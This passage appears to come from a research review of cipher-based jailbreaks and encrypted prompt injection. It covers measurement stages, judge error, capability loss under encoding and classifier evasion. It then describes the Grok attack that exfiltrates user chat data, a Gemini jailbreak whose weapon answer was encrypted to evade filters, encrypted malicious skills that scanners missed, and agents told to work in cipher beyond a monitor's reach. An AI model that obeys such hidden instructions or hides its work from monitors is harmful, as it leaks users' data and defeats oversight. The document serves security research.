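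The results may depend heavily on that decision, as the paper's two versions suggest. Base64 got past GPT-4o's checks 39.8% of the time in the first version and 92.3% in the second. The bypass rate for the layered attack changed far less, from 84.7% to 94.6%, and its execution rate stayed at about 71%. The first version used a different set of 2,448 requests, and the service may have changed between the tests. But a change in how to classify refusals could also explain the large change in the Base64 figure, since Base64 attempts mostly end in refusals.

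Other details make it hard to know exactly what the tests involved. Two descriptions of the method apply the ciphers in opposite orders, so "outer layer" and "inner layer" have no fixed meaning. The first version's appendix lists 100 requests, not 2,448, and labels the category counts "illustrative placeholders".

The ablations raise a similar doubt about bypass. Splitting without a cipher got through in only 1.2% of attempts, while the comparison method that also relied on splitting got through in 80%. The wording around the request presumably differed. Either the filter or the model might react to that wording, and a short refusal from either would look the same in the log.

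However the failures are sorted, the models appear to have answered a much larger share of the requests they decoded under layered ciphers than under Base64. The rate of execution given reconstruction is P(X) divided by P(R). Since P(R) can't exceed 100%, this rate can't be lower than the overall execution rate. Even if every failed layered attempt was a refusal by a model that had decoded the request, the models would still have answered 70% of the layered requests they decoded. For Base64, the same assumption gives 17% instead of 18%. The Base64 figure would be much too low only if the study had greatly overcounted reconstructions, which is unlikely for GPT-4o at least, since it decoded every Base64 request in the tests by Handa and colleagues.

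Relabelling the failures cannot remove the large difference at the last stage, or the difference between the full attack (70% or more) and the versions with a part missing (50% or less). The split between blocked prompts, failed decodings and refusals is much less reliable. Much of the apparent loss of bypass in the ablations could be the models refusing requests they had decoded.

### How judges move failures between stages

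The discussion so far assumes that the execution scores are accurate. Scoring execution means deciding whether each answer carries out the request, and with thousands of answers, an automated judge usually does this. The simplest kind searches for phrases such as "I cannot" and counts any reply without one as a success. If a model decodes "water the plants" as "wafer the pants" and responds to that instead, the judge finds no refusal and records a successful jailbreak, although the attempt failed at reconstruction.

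Judges that look for the request itself in a reply can mistake a refusal for a success. The first version of *RoguePrompt* lists five ways of scoring, one of which counts a reply as a success if it shares a run of words with the hidden request. "I can't explain how to water the plants" would pass, although it is a refusal. A match is reasonable evidence of reconstruction but not of execution.

*A STRONGREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) measures how useful an answer would be to the attacker. The researchers tried to reproduce a reported 43% success rate for translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found that GPT-4's answers were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their benchmark, StrongREJECT, has 313 requests in six categories. They checked that models from the major providers refused every request. They also checked that a person with internet access could write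 a good answer within an hour, because otherwise a weak answer might only mean that the question was too hard.

A language model then scores each answer with this formula:

score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

"Refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. The judge rates how specific and how convincing the answer is, each from 1 to 5, and the ratings are rescaled to run from 0 to 1. An answer rated 2 for specific and 4 for convincing scores (0.25 + 0.75)/2, or 0.5. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer rated 1 on both.

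To test the formula, Souly and colleagues had five people rate 1,361 answers to requests made with 17 jailbreaks, then compared the median rating for each answer with several judges' scores. The table shows each judge's average error on the 0-to-1 scale. A positive number means the judge overestimated harm. The last column shows how well each judge's ranking of the jailbreaks matched the human ranking for GPT-3.5 Turbo, where 1 means the same order and −1 means the reverse.

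| Judge | Average error | Agreement on ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Language model asked whether the reply was a refusal | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| OpenAI moderation service | −0.16 | −0.10 |
| HarmBench classifier | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT, scored with the formula | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Judges that looked only for refusals overestimated harm by a third to a half of the scale. They also tended to rank the jailbreaks in the wrong order, giving high scores to methods that people found ineffective. Souly and colleagues explain this by distinguishing a model's willingness to answer from its ability to answer well.

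The team that designed StrongREJECT also ran this comparison, but a later test supports the result. *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators* (Mu, 2026) compared six judges on 400 answers labelled by people. StrongREJECT agreed with the labels 89.5% of the time, second to a newer judge, JADES, at 92.3%. JADES breaks each request into smaller questions and scores the answer to each. It had some advantage because its developers also built the set of 400 answers, but it came first on a second set too.

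Even an accurate execution score doesn't show at which stage an attack failed. StrongREJECT gives a refusal 0 and a garbled decoding a score close to 0, so researchers who use only this score can't tell whether the model refused the request or decoded it incorrectly.

Changing the judge that scores replies can erase a finding. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses*, Niloy and Rahaman (2026) tested seven open models on five kinds of jailbreak, one of which disguised requests with Base64, ROT13 and other methods. Their first judge counted any reply of at least 50 tokens as a successful jailbreak unless it contained one of 20 refusal phrases. In the October 2026 version of the paper, they used that judge's results to argue that the training behind different Llama models affected safety more than model size did.

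In the revised version, this judge gave two Llama models success rates of 16.8% and 40.8%. A second judge, which assessed the content of the replies, gave them 17.2% and 18.4%. The gap between the two models shrank from 24 percentage points to 1.2, and Mistral 7B looked the most vulnerable instead. Niloy and Rahaman report that their first judge's length rule had counted many confused decodings as successes. A model that rambles while trying to decode a request will easily write 50 tokens.

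The second judge is probably better, but nobody has checked it against human ratings, and it was given only the first 500 characters of each reply. Its criterion for success is also broad, since it counted 62.3% of the disguised requests as successful but labelled only 7.1% of the replies harmful.

*Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) describes earlier work in which changing the judge reversed which of two Claude models appeared more vulnerable to a jailbreak. With a rule-based judge, the jailbreak's success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

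Errors in the other direction make models look safer than they are. Models often respond to an encoded prompt by repeating the coded text, neither decoding nor refusing it. In *Refusing Everything Looks Safe*, Zhang and colleagues told their judge to count mere repetition as refusal, as many testers might. When they gave it 1,500 replies consisting only of coded text, it classified every one as a refusal. In two independent labellings of a sample of replies to encoded prompts that the judge had classified as refusals, an estimated 63% and 49% were repetition or irrelevant. In a stage-by-stage study, such replies belong under failed reconstruction, because counting them as refusals credits safety training for a model's inability to decode the prompt.

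Guard models are poor judges of execution because they are trained to recognise harmful text, not to decide whether a task has been completed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of attacks that hide requests in code, found that a guard could flag an exchange as harmful because the reply repeated the request, even if the model had added nothing harmful.

### Correcting for a judge's mistakes

If a tester knows how often a judge is wrong, some of the error can be removed. Let t be the true success rate, r the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and f the share of failures that it wrongly counts as successes. The judge will report

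reported = r × t + f × (1 − t)

and solving for t gives

t = (reported − f) / (r − f)

*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (Gao, 2026) provides figures for this calculation. On 596 human-labelled answers, the HarmBench classifier recognised 97.4% of the harmful ones, and the published scores imply that it also flagged about 16% of the harmless ones. With this judge, an attack that never worked would appear to succeed about 16% of the time, and a reported success rate of 50% would correspond to a true rate of about 42%.

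Gao recommends a simpler correction, multiplying the reported rate by the judge's precision, the share of its positive verdicts that are right. Precision was 83.5% here, so a reported 50% again becomes about 42%. But precision depends on how common real successes are. For the attack that never works, this correction turns a reported 16% into 13%, although the true rate is zero.

Neither method helps much if the judge misses most harmful answers. Gao also tested three small general-purpose models as judges, which identified between 6% and 65% of the harmful answers. Adding a one-sentence refusal before a harmful answer changed between 39% and 88% of their correct verdicts. This matters for encoded requests because a model may begin with a disclaimer, decode the text and then answer.

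Repeated attempts make a false positive much more likely. Many studies count a request as broken if the judge flags any of several replies as harmful. If a judge wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies and its errors are independent, it has a 99.4% chance of flagging at least one of 100 harmless replies. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found this problem with Best-of-N, an attack that keeps trying variations of a prompt. In one comparison, Best-of-N had the highest reported success rate but the lowest after correction for the judge's precision. The paper recommends collecting several flagged replies for each request instead of stopping at the first.

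### A protocol for separate measurement

A sound test first records whether the filter blocks each prompt, before any model replies. *Depth, Not Breadth* does this with two guards in front of three different models. With WildGuard, the number of requests that got through was the same for all three models, and with Llama Guard 3 it differed by at most two in 100. Comparing these numbers is a useful check, because a filter that reads only the prompt should give the same result whichever model is behind it. Among the requests that got through, the share that led to a jailbreak did depend on the model.

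Even a direct measurement can misread a guard's verdict. In *Unread or Unenforced?*, Zhang and colleagues took each guard's verdict from the probabilities it gave to "safe" and "unsafe". One guard outputs two line breaks before its verdict, so when they read the probabilities at the first position, it appeared to block nothing, although it actually blocked almost everything. They now check that nearly all the probability falls on the two labels.

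Outside testers usually cannot see a commercial filter's verdict. They can report visible blocks, refusals and answers, but should not count every attempt without a visible block as a filter bypass.

Decoding needs a separate test on harmless text. The tester takes harmless sentences similar in length and vocabulary to the forbidden requests, encodes them the same way, and asks the model only to decode them. A model has no reason to refuse a sentence like "water the plants", so a failure reflects its ability to decode. The tester should first check that the encoded prompts are correct, as in *Blind, Not Weak* (2026), where all 120 Base64 prompts decoded exactly to the original requests. Scoring should allow for small errors, since Zhang and colleagues accepted only exact matches and counted some nearly perfect decodings as failures.

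The harmless test also helps with silent refusals. Suppose a model decodes 80% of the harmless sentences and answers 20% of the forbidden requests that get past the filter. If forbidden requests are equally easy to decode, the model answers about 25% (0.20/0.80) of those it decodes. That assumption seems reasonable when the two sets are well matched. Zhang and colleagues compared decoding rates for harmful and harmless requests in 16 combinations of model and encoding, and the rates differed by no more than two percentage points in 15 of them. A tester can also encode ordinary benchmark questions to check whether the model can use the decoded text, as in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026).

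If the decoding test cannot be run or gives no clear result, the right entry is "unmeasured". Zhang and colleagues at first recorded such cases as failures to decode, which made missing data look like a finding about the models.

The next step is to separate the encoding from the words around it. The same role-play, instructions and announcement of a code should also go out with the request in plain text. For a chatbot that can't discuss plants, the full set has six kinds of prompt:

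| Request | No framing | Framing, plain text | Framing, encoded text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbidden ("water the plants") | Normal refusal rate | Effect of the framing | Effect of framing and encoding |
| Allowed ("wash the dishes") | Normal false refusals | False refusals caused by the framing | False refusals caused by both |

Comparing the second and third columns shows what the encoding adds. Comparing the rows shows whether the model still distinguishes forbidden requests from allowed ones. Mistral 7B, for example, refused every request that Zhang and colleagues sent in a bold mathematical alphabet, whether harmful or harmless. The decoding test showed that it refused because it could not read that alphabet at all, but a test using only harmful requests would have made it appear perfectly safe.

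Zhang and colleagues looked at eleven papers on attacks that transform the prompt and found only one, by Handa and colleagues, that reported how often models rejected harmless requests transformed the same way. In that paper, one model rejected 40% of the harmless requests written in one cipher.

Finally, each conditional rate needs its count and an interval. For k successes in n attempts, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, the 95% Wilson interval is

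[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

The intervals given here never go below 0% or above 100%, as those from the simplest textbook formula can. *RoguePrompt* reports that GPT-4o executed 223 of the 257 layered prompts it reconstructed, or 87% (interval 82% to 90%). For Base64, it executed 54 of 289, or 19% (interval 15% to 24%). Chance in the choice of requests cannot explain a gap that large.

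The interval matters more when few attempts get past the earlier stages. With splitting and no cipher, only 11 of the 939 attempts reached reconstruction, and eight of those led to execution. That is 73%, but the interval runs from 43% to 90%, and even this is too narrow if some of the 11 are the same request sent to different models.

The interval accounts for chance in the choice of requests, but not for a biased judge or a change in the service. Repeating the test helps show how stable the results are. When Zhang and colleagues reran their prompts with settings meant to make the models deterministic, 1% to 4% of the refusal verdicts still changed.

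Publishing the values of Bᵢ, Rᵢ and Xᵢ for every prompt would let others recalculate all these rates. For *RoguePrompt*, it would also show whether the models decoded the same requests without cipher B as they did under the full attack.

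## How much of a model's ability survives encoding

An encoded request can get past the filter, reach the model intact and receive a full but wrong answer. Suppose the chatbot that isn't allowed to discuss plants decodes a question about watering a cactus and replies, in confident detail, that it needs half a litre every morning, which would kill it. The attack has succeeded at execution, and a judge that rates how specific and convincing a reply is, as StrongREJECT does, could give this one the top score.

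The jailbreak tax is the accuracy a model loses when someone jailbreaks it:

relative loss = (baseline accuracy − jailbroken accuracy) / baseline accuracy

If a model answers 80 of 100 plant questions correctly in plain English and 60 when the same questions are encoded, the relative loss is (80 − 60)/80, or 25%. The drop is also 20 percentage points, so it matters which figure a study reports.

### How to measure a wrong answer to a forbidden question

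Nikolić, Sun and colleagues introduced the measure in *The Jailbreak Tax* (2025). Few people can tell whether instructions for a weapon are correct, and outsiders rarely have a version of the model without safety training to compare with, so they made models refuse harmless questions that have known answers. They told Llama 3.1 models not to answer questions about biology or maths, or trained them to refuse. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they reworded school maths problems, for example by changing apples to bombs, which left the sums unchanged but triggered the model's own refusals. They used a matching set about unicorns and magic potions to check that the odd subject matter wasn't causing the mistakes.

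Of the eight jailbreaks tested, the one that reduced accuracy most used a second model to keep rewriting the prompt until the first model answered. It cut accuracy on school maths by up to 92%. Filling the prompt with examples of a compliant assistant reduced accuracy very little. How often a jailbreak got an answer did not predict how good the answer was. None of the eight used a cipher, and the closest method was translation into Chinese, Serbian or Swahili.

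Nikolić and colleagues calculate jailbroken accuracy only over the questions the model did not refuse. At one point they write that a maths jailbreak succeeds only if the answer is right, which would leave no wrong answers to measure, but their formula and results include every question the model answered. Other studies count refusals as wrong answers, which can change the result a great deal. Suppose the model with 80% baseline accuracy refuses 40 of 100 encoded questions and gets 45 of the other 60 right. Over the 60 it answered, its accuracy is 75% and the loss is about 6%. Over all 100, its accuracy is 45% and the loss is 44%.

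Multiple-choice tests add another complication, because a model that has decoded nothing can still guess. Cunningham and colleagues tested Claude Opus 4 on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options each. It scored 74.2% on the plain questions, and 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks that split up the request and disguised the answer. The formula gives losses of 56% and 34%. But guessing would score 25%, so the model had only 49.2 points to lose, and it lost 85% and 51% of those. The gap between the two jailbreaks worried Cunningham and colleagues more than either loss, because it suggested that attackers could look for jailbreaks that reduce ability less.

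### Stronger models lose less

In *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (May 2026), Zhu, Wang and colleagues at Anthropic ran 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, from the small Haiku 4.5 to Opus 4.6. Nineteen of the jailbreaks used ciphers, and the rest used methods such as role-play and planted instructions. Most came from people who attack working systems, through Anthropic's jailbreak bounties or specialist testing organisations.

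The researchers used five sets of multiple-choice questions, most of them about biology. For each jailbreak, they tried ten ways of prompting, such as asking for the answer directly, asking for long reasoning, or telling the model to decode everything first, and kept the best score, as an attacker who tunes the prompt would. No single way was best in more than about a fifth of the 840 combinations of model, jailbreak and question set, so a study that used only one would overstate the loss of ability. Asking directly was most often best for Haiku 4.5, while telling the model to decode first was most often best for Opus 4.6 at its maximum thinking setting.

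The table shows the percentage of baseline accuracy each model lost, averaged over the jailbreaks and calculated from the published scores. Opus 4.6 appears twice, once with maximum thinking and once without.

| Model | GPQA Diamond (science) | WMDP Bio (biology facts) | VCT (virology) | ProtocolQA (lab procedures) | CloningScenarios (DNA cloning) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku 4.5 | 39 | 33 | 32 | 30 | 31 | 33.1 |
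| Sonnet 4 | 27 | 14 | 34 | 18 | 30 | 24.3 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 24 | 10 | 21 | 11 | 27 | 18.6 |
| Opus 4.5 | 18 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 17 | 11.8 |
| Opus 4.6 | 17 | 6 | 12 | 4 | 17 | 11.4 |
| Opus 4.6, maximum thinking | 6 | 2 | 6 | 0 | 25 | 7.7 |

Nearly two thirds of the final 7.7% comes from the cloning questions. Without them, the mean loss would be 3.5%. Relative loss can also mislead. On the cloning questions, it rose from 17% to 25% with maximum thinking, even though the jailbroken model's score improved from 62.7% to 73.2%, because the score on the plain questions improved more, from 75.8% to 97.0%. An attacker cares about the jailbroken score, and on all five sets Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking scored higher jailbroken than Sonnet 4.5 did on plain questions.

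The cloning scores are also the noisiest. The plain ones are all consistent with a set of 33 questions, where each question is worth about three percentage points. If ten prompting methods each had a true accuracy of 60% and their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 73% on 33 questions by chance. The baseline benefits from the same effect, so much of it cancels out, but differences of a few points in that column mean little.

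The downward trend contradicts an earlier result. Nikolić and colleagues compared Llama 3.1 models with 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters and found that the larger ones lost about as much as the smaller ones. The type of jailbreak may explain the difference. A reversible cipher preserves every detail of the question, so a model that decodes better recovers more of it. When another model rewrites a prompt, it may bury or distort details that even a strong model can't recover, although in some attacks the researchers instructed the rewriting model to leave the question itself unchanged. Searching for the best of ten prompting methods also helps strong models more, and the Llama tests didn't include that search.

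The average loss over 28 jailbreaks is also a poor guide to the effect of any one of them. Base64 and Morse code hardly reduced the stronger Claude models' ability, whereas none of the four small open models that Zhang and colleagues tested could read Base64 at all. A few ciphers still caused a substantial loss in every Claude model. Most of the jailbreaks without ciphers caused little loss in models above Haiku 4.5, which lowers the average.

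Opus 4.6 is no longer Anthropic's strongest model, and tests of newer models have mostly not measured how much ability survives encoding. FAR.AI, a safety research group, reports in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held in its tests, while getting a jailbreak to work reliably on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro cost under $300 each. The trend in the table suggests that newer models would lose even less accuracy to a cipher they can read, but this extrapolates from one company's models.

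### Where the accuracy goes

Much of the loss seems to happen during decoding. Zhu and colleagues checked transcripts of Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 on GPQA Diamond and found that success at decoding correlated strongly with accuracy (r = 0.793). Opus 4.5 could read four encodings that Haiku 4.5 could not. If the correlation pools the three models, part of it would arise simply because stronger models are better at both decoding and science.

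Jailbreaks that added more tokens to the question tended to reduce accuracy more, with a rank correlation of 0.69 overall and 0.85 on GPQA Diamond (1 would mean the two orderings match exactly). The pattern held among the ciphers and among the other jailbreaks, so it isn't just a difference between the two groups. How unlikely the text was under a language model did not predict the loss of accuracy. The link with length fits the idea that decoding errors add up over longer text, and it suggests that a layer of hexadecimal lowers accuracy more than a layer of ROT13.

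The model still has to answer the question after decoding it, and accuracy fell more on questions that need more reasoning. Zhu and colleagues measured how much reasoning a question set needs by comparing each model's best score on the plain questions with its score when it had to answer immediately. Reasoning added about one point on WMDP Bio and 25 points on GPQA Diamond. Averaged over all the models, jailbreaks reduced accuracy by 12.0% on WMDP Bio and 21.8% on GPQA Diamond.

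For Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the rank correlation between reasoning demand and lost accuracy was 0.90, which means that only one neighbouring pair of the five question sets was out of order. The correlation calculated from the published scores is only 0.60 for Opus 4.6 with maximum thinking, because it lost very little on GPQA Diamond, the set that needs the most reasoning. Haiku 4.5 lost about a third of its accuracy on every set, presumably because it often failed to decode the question and so never began reasoning about it. Zhu and colleagues suggest that decoding and reasoning compete for the same capacity, but they did not test this.

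### Getting past the classifier

Even a jailbreak that doesn't reduce the model's ability is harmless if the filter always catches it. Zhu and colleagues therefore tried each jailbreak on 25 harmful biology prompts, using the three models in the study that Anthropic protects with its strongest classifiers. They then ran the deployed classifier, which evaluates the prompt and reply together, on each exchange.

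Most of the jailbreaks almost never evaded the classifier, whether they reduced the model's accuracy a lot or a little. One complex cipher evaded it in 52% to 92% of cases but reduced the models' accuracy by about a third. These rates are rough because they are based on 25 prompts. The 95% interval is 33% to 70% for the lower rate and 75% to 98% for the higher one.

Evasion here means only that the classifier did not block the exchange. If the model misreads the cipher and writes about something else, the classifier has nothing to block, and the attempt still counts as an evasion. A cipher that neither the model nor the filter can read may therefore seem more useful to an attacker than it is. Zhu and colleagues measured accuracy on the multiple-choice questions and did not score these 25 sets of replies for correctness, so the accuracy and evasion figures can't be combined into a rate of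 correct harmful answers.

The ciphers therefore still involved a trade-off. The classifier caught most of the ciphers that models read easily, and the one that often got through was also hard for the model to read. Attackers can avoid this trade-off by giving up ciphers. Text found by an automated search and placed in front of an unencoded request evaded the classifier nearly every time and reduced accuracy by less than 5%.

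### What a safety argument can count on

Developers have used the jailbreak tax as a reason to think their models are safe to release. In its risk report of February 2026, Anthropic assumes that a non-expert trying to make a biological weapon would need help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, and so would need a jailbreak that works on nearly every question and leaves the answers accurate. According to the report, most of the jailbreaks that outside testers had found damaged the model's abilities, sometimes substantially, though this was "based on limited testing". The argument also relies on the classifiers and on the rarity of publicly known universal jailbreaks.

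Three months later, Zhu and colleagues recommended that safety arguments for the strongest models should not rely on jailbreaks causing a meaningful loss of ability. Their results justify that as a general rule, because the loss shrank with nearly every stronger model and some jailbreaks caused almost none. However, the relevant figure for such an argument is the loss under jailbreaks that get past the classifier, which was about a third for the complex cipher. The 7.7% average is unsuitable because it includes many jailbreaks that the classifier stops.

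If a model loses a third of its accuracy, the effect on a long project could be large. When a task has ten steps and each needs a correct answer, the chance of getting all ten right is about 35% at 90% accuracy per step, but about 0.6% at 60%. This assumes the attacker never notices a mistake. Someone who can check an answer against a textbook, or ask again in different words, would recover part of the loss, and a person with some training would recover more than a novice.

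The comparison with the model's own baseline also doesn't account for the other tools an attacker could use. Anthropic's draft scale for rating jailbreaks, which covers only cybersecurity, measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. Unreliable answers lower the rating if it takes an expert to pick out the good ones. On such a scale, a jailbroken model that has lost a quarter of its accuracy can still be dangerous if no other available tool comes close. If free tools can already do the same work, a jailbreak may add little even when the model keeps all of its accuracy.

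### What multiple-choice questions leave out

Choosing a multiple-choice answer is easier than writing out a procedure. A model that has recovered only the gist of a question may recognise the right option even if it couldn't have produced the answer itself. In some of their prompting methods, Zhu and colleagues also sent the answer options in plain text in a second message. A model that had failed to decode the question could then infer the subject from the options and make an educated guess, so its score would understate how much the cipher had impaired it.

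The questions were also harmless, because the models would not have answered harmful ones in plain form. Zhu and colleagues assume that the same loss occurs with harmful requests. But a model that has decoded a harmful request might refuse it or give a deliberately vague answer, and a test on cloning questions would not detect either.

Good answers to hard questions are not enough to complete a project. In a trial described in Anthropic's risk report, people had two days to draft a plan for a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 with its safeguards removed scored 63% on the graders' rubric and those with only the internet scored 25%, but every plan had critical failures. Anthropic acknowledges that it is hard to judge from test results how much a model would help a real attacker, partly because experts disagree about how much practical skill such work takes.

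Zhu and colleagues tested longer tasks by giving 30 open-ended biology problems to a version of Opus 4.6 without refusals, working as a research agent that could search the web and delegate to other agents. At first the agent decoded its instructions once and did everything else in plain text, where a monitor could read it. The researchers then told it to stay in cipher throughout. Across nine jailbreaks, five of them ciphers, the mean performance loss was 40%, compared with 8% to 15% for the same model on the multiple-choice questions. The loss was only 1.7% with ROT13 but 60.7% with Morse code, which strong models read almost perfectly in a single question. Guo and colleagues likewise found that models can translate a cipher well and still reason badly in it.

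The agent kept to the code in 27.5% to 76.5% of its turns, depending on the cipher, so the test does not measure how well an agent would work entirely in cipher or how much of its work a monitor would have missed.

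## Encoded instructions that agents decode with tools

In a jailbreak, the user hides a request they want answered. An agent is a language model with tools such as a web browser, a file system or a program that runs code. It can also receive hidden requests from strangers, because it reads pages and files that other people wrote, and any of them could contain an instruction.

**Prompt injection** is an attack that plants instructions in material a model processes, so that the model does what the attacker wants instead of what the user asked. It is indirect when the instructions arrive through a web page, an email or a file. The attack works because models can't reliably tell an untrusted sender's text from the user's, as Ars Technica's *Grok exfiltrates user data when malicious instructions are encrypted* (2026) explains.

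Suppose a household agent can read web pages and control the garden sprinklers. A user asks it to summarise a recipe page where somebody has put "water the plants" at the bottom, and the agent turns on the sprinklers. Watering plants is an acceptable request, and it is an attack here only because the user didn't make it. Refusal training and content filters mostly target harmful requests, so they may miss an injected instruction even when it is written in plain English.

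### What a code tool adds

Strong encryption is impractical for a model working alone, but an agent can write a few lines of code and let the computer do the calculation. Typically, the program turns a password into a key, k, and uses the key to recover the plain text p from the coded text c:

k = F(password, salt), p = Dec(k, c)

F is a deliberately slow function, and the salt is a random value sent with the coded text. Many modern schemes also include a check value, so one wrong character produces an error message instead of a garbled sentence. The model must therefore decode the text exactly, because it can no longer recover the gist and guess the rest.

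An input filter can't read text encrypted with a 256-bit key unless it has the key. There are about 10⁷⁷ possible 256-bit keys, compared with 25 for a shift cipher. A computer testing a trillion keys a second since the Big Bang would have tried about 4 × 10²⁹ of them.

In practice, as in jailbreak prompts, the key usually comes with the message. But to use it, the filter would have to identify the key, the message and the decoding procedure, and then run that procedure, which would make the filter itself an agent following directions from an untrusted page.

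When an agent decodes an instruction with a tool, the plain text first appears in the tool's output. If the program prints its result, the operator can check that text before the agent does anything else, which isn't possible when a model decodes silently.

### Chat theft from Grok

In August 2026 the security company Adversa AI published an attack of this kind on Grok, xAI's chatbot. Adversa AI's *Zero-click Grok data theft* (2026) calls the method cryptographic context injection. The attacker puts an encrypted message on an ordinary-looking web page, along with the key and instructions for decrypting it. When a user asks Grok to summarise the page, Grok decrypts the message in its sandbox, an isolated environment for running code.

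The hidden instructions direct Grok to collect the user's name, approximate location, subscription tier and every prompt in the conversation. Grok then puts these into a web address on the attacker's server and opens it, which sends the data to the attacker. In Adversa's demonstration, the user saw no warning and Grok did not ask for confirmation.

The attack worked in roughly 40% of about 20 attempts, according to Cyber Security News' *Grok Zero-Click Attack Steals Chat Data Using Encrypted Prompt Injection* (2026). The failures came from decryption errors, not from blocked prompts. If decryption errors explain every failure, all the attempts got past the input checks, and Grok carried out the instructions each of the roughly eight times it reconstructed them. With only eight cases, the 95% interval for that rate is 68% to 100%.

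Adversa argues that the sandbox makes the instructions more persuasive, because a model treats the output of its own code as more trustworthy than text on a web page. This is plausible, but the demonstration doesn't test it. A fair comparison would measure how often Grok follows the same instructions when they appear on the page in plain text and when a program prints them. Adversa also acknowledges that a weaker encoding might have passed the same filters, so it is unclear how much the encryption contributed.

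Adversa's lead researcher, Rony Utevsky, explained in The Register's *Grok chat duped into swallowing injected instructions* that the same method could not steal data from Google's Gemini because Gemini's code tool could not reach outside websites. Adversa instead used the method as a jailbreak, with the attacker as the user. Gemini decrypted the request, wrote instructions for an incendiary weapon and encrypted its answer in the sandbox, so any filter on the visible reply received only encrypted text.

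Adversa reported the Grok attack to xAI on June 3, 2026. xAI acknowledged the report but gave no date for a fix, and did not reply to further messages on August 4 and 10. The attack still worked on August 19. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, did not respond to The Register, and there seems to be no public report of a fix since. Adversa did not notify Google, whose vulnerability reporting programme excludes jailbreaks, but the success rate on Gemini had fallen sharply by August, perhaps because Google had changed its filters, its model or both. Cyber Security News knew of no criminal use of the method at the time.

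### Encrypted instructions in skills

In a larger study, *Encrypted Skills Can Become New Security Exploits*, Chen, Chen and Yu (2026) looked more closely at what agents do after decrypting a message. They hid instructions in skills, which are files that teach an agent a task such as editing presentations. People often install skills written by strangers. Encoded injections are older than this study. Chen and colleagues credit Greshake and colleagues with showing in 2023 that Microsoft's Bing Chat would decode and follow an injection encoded in Base64.

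The researchers took 139 pairs from an existing benchmark, each made up of an ordinary user task and a planted instruction. In one pair, the user wants a closing slide added to a financial report, and the planted instruction is to back up the file to a server. In the simple version of the attack, a letter cipher hides the instruction, and a separate skill explains how to undo the cipher. In the layered version, strong encryption hides the instruction. An enciphered note contains the password and directs the agent to decrypt the message and carry it out, and another skill supplies a decryption program.

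Bypass here means that a scanner approves the skill before anyone installs it. Cisco's AI Skill Scanner flagged six of the 139 skills in the simple version and four in the layered one, and a second scanner, SkillRisk, flagged none. Chen and colleagues caution that the hidden text may not have triggered even those few alarms. They report no scans of the same instructions in plain text, so the results don't show how much the encoding helped.

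After bypass, the agent has to decide to decrypt the text, although its user never mentioned it. This step is usually assumed in a chat jailbreak. The agent then has to recover the whole final instruction (reconstruction) and act on it (execution). Chen and colleagues also recorded whether the action achieved its goal, since an agent can obey and still fail, for instance if a command doesn't work.

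The table shows percentages for the eight models. "Acted" is the share of recovered instructions that the agent tried to carry out, calculated from the published rates. "Goal" is the share of all 139 cases in which the attack achieved its aim.

| Model | Recovered, simple | Acted, simple | Goal, simple | Recovered, layered | Acted, layered | Goal, layered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 53.2 | 84 | 31.7 | 71.2 | 73 | 40.3 |
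| Gemma 4 26B | 46.8 | 68 | 20.9 | 26.6 | 51 | 7.2 |
| Muse Glimmer 30B | 84.2 | 76 | 47.5 | 93.5 | 62 | 36.0 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 78.4 | 10 | 5.8 | 38.8 | 13 | 4.3 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 15.1 | 33 | 5.0 | 61.9 | 14 | 6.5 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 25.9 | 61 | 11.5 | 94.2 | 42 | 29.5 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 55.4 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.0 | – | 0.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 60.4 | 51 | 20.1 | 36.0 | 6 | 2.2 |

Some agents had little difficulty with strong encryption when they could use a program to decrypt it. GPT-6 Sol tried to decrypt 136 of the layered messages and recovered 131. With the simple cipher, it tried only 46 times and recovered 36 messages. The layered attack therefore succeeded more often against Sol mainly because Sol tried to decrypt more of the messages, not because it was more likely to comply after decrypting them.

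In six of the seven models that recovered any instructions, agents acted on a smaller share of them in the layered version. Qwen was the exception, but its share rose only slightly, from 11 of 109 to 7 of 54. In the jailbreak studies by Nguyen and colleagues and by Tafreshian, by contrast, models answered a larger share of decoded requests when the ciphers were stacked. Agents may have acted less often here because a password hidden in one line that unlocks another looks more like an attack. But the two versions also used different tools, and the agents recovered different sets of instructions in each, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the extra layer.

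Qwen sometimes decoded the enciphered note, identified it as a prompt injection and stopped before decrypting the main message. Because only the final instruction counts as recovered, Qwen's lower recovery rate in the layered version partly reflects cases where it recognized the attack. The same might partly explain Claude Haiku's recovery rate of zero, since Haiku tried to decrypt something in 87 cases, but Chen and colleagues do not say why it never succeeded.

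The Claude service also ended some runs with a refusal error, 41 times for Sonnet in the simple version and 40 in the layered one. These errors stopped the user's own task too. Even so, a fifth of the attacks on Sonnet in the simple version achieved their goal.

The agents sometimes decoded the cipher without help. When the researchers removed the skill that explained it and said only that the line was coded, the simple attack still succeeded in 46% of cases with Muse Glimmer, almost as often as before. With Gemma 4 31B, the success rate fell from 32% to 14%.

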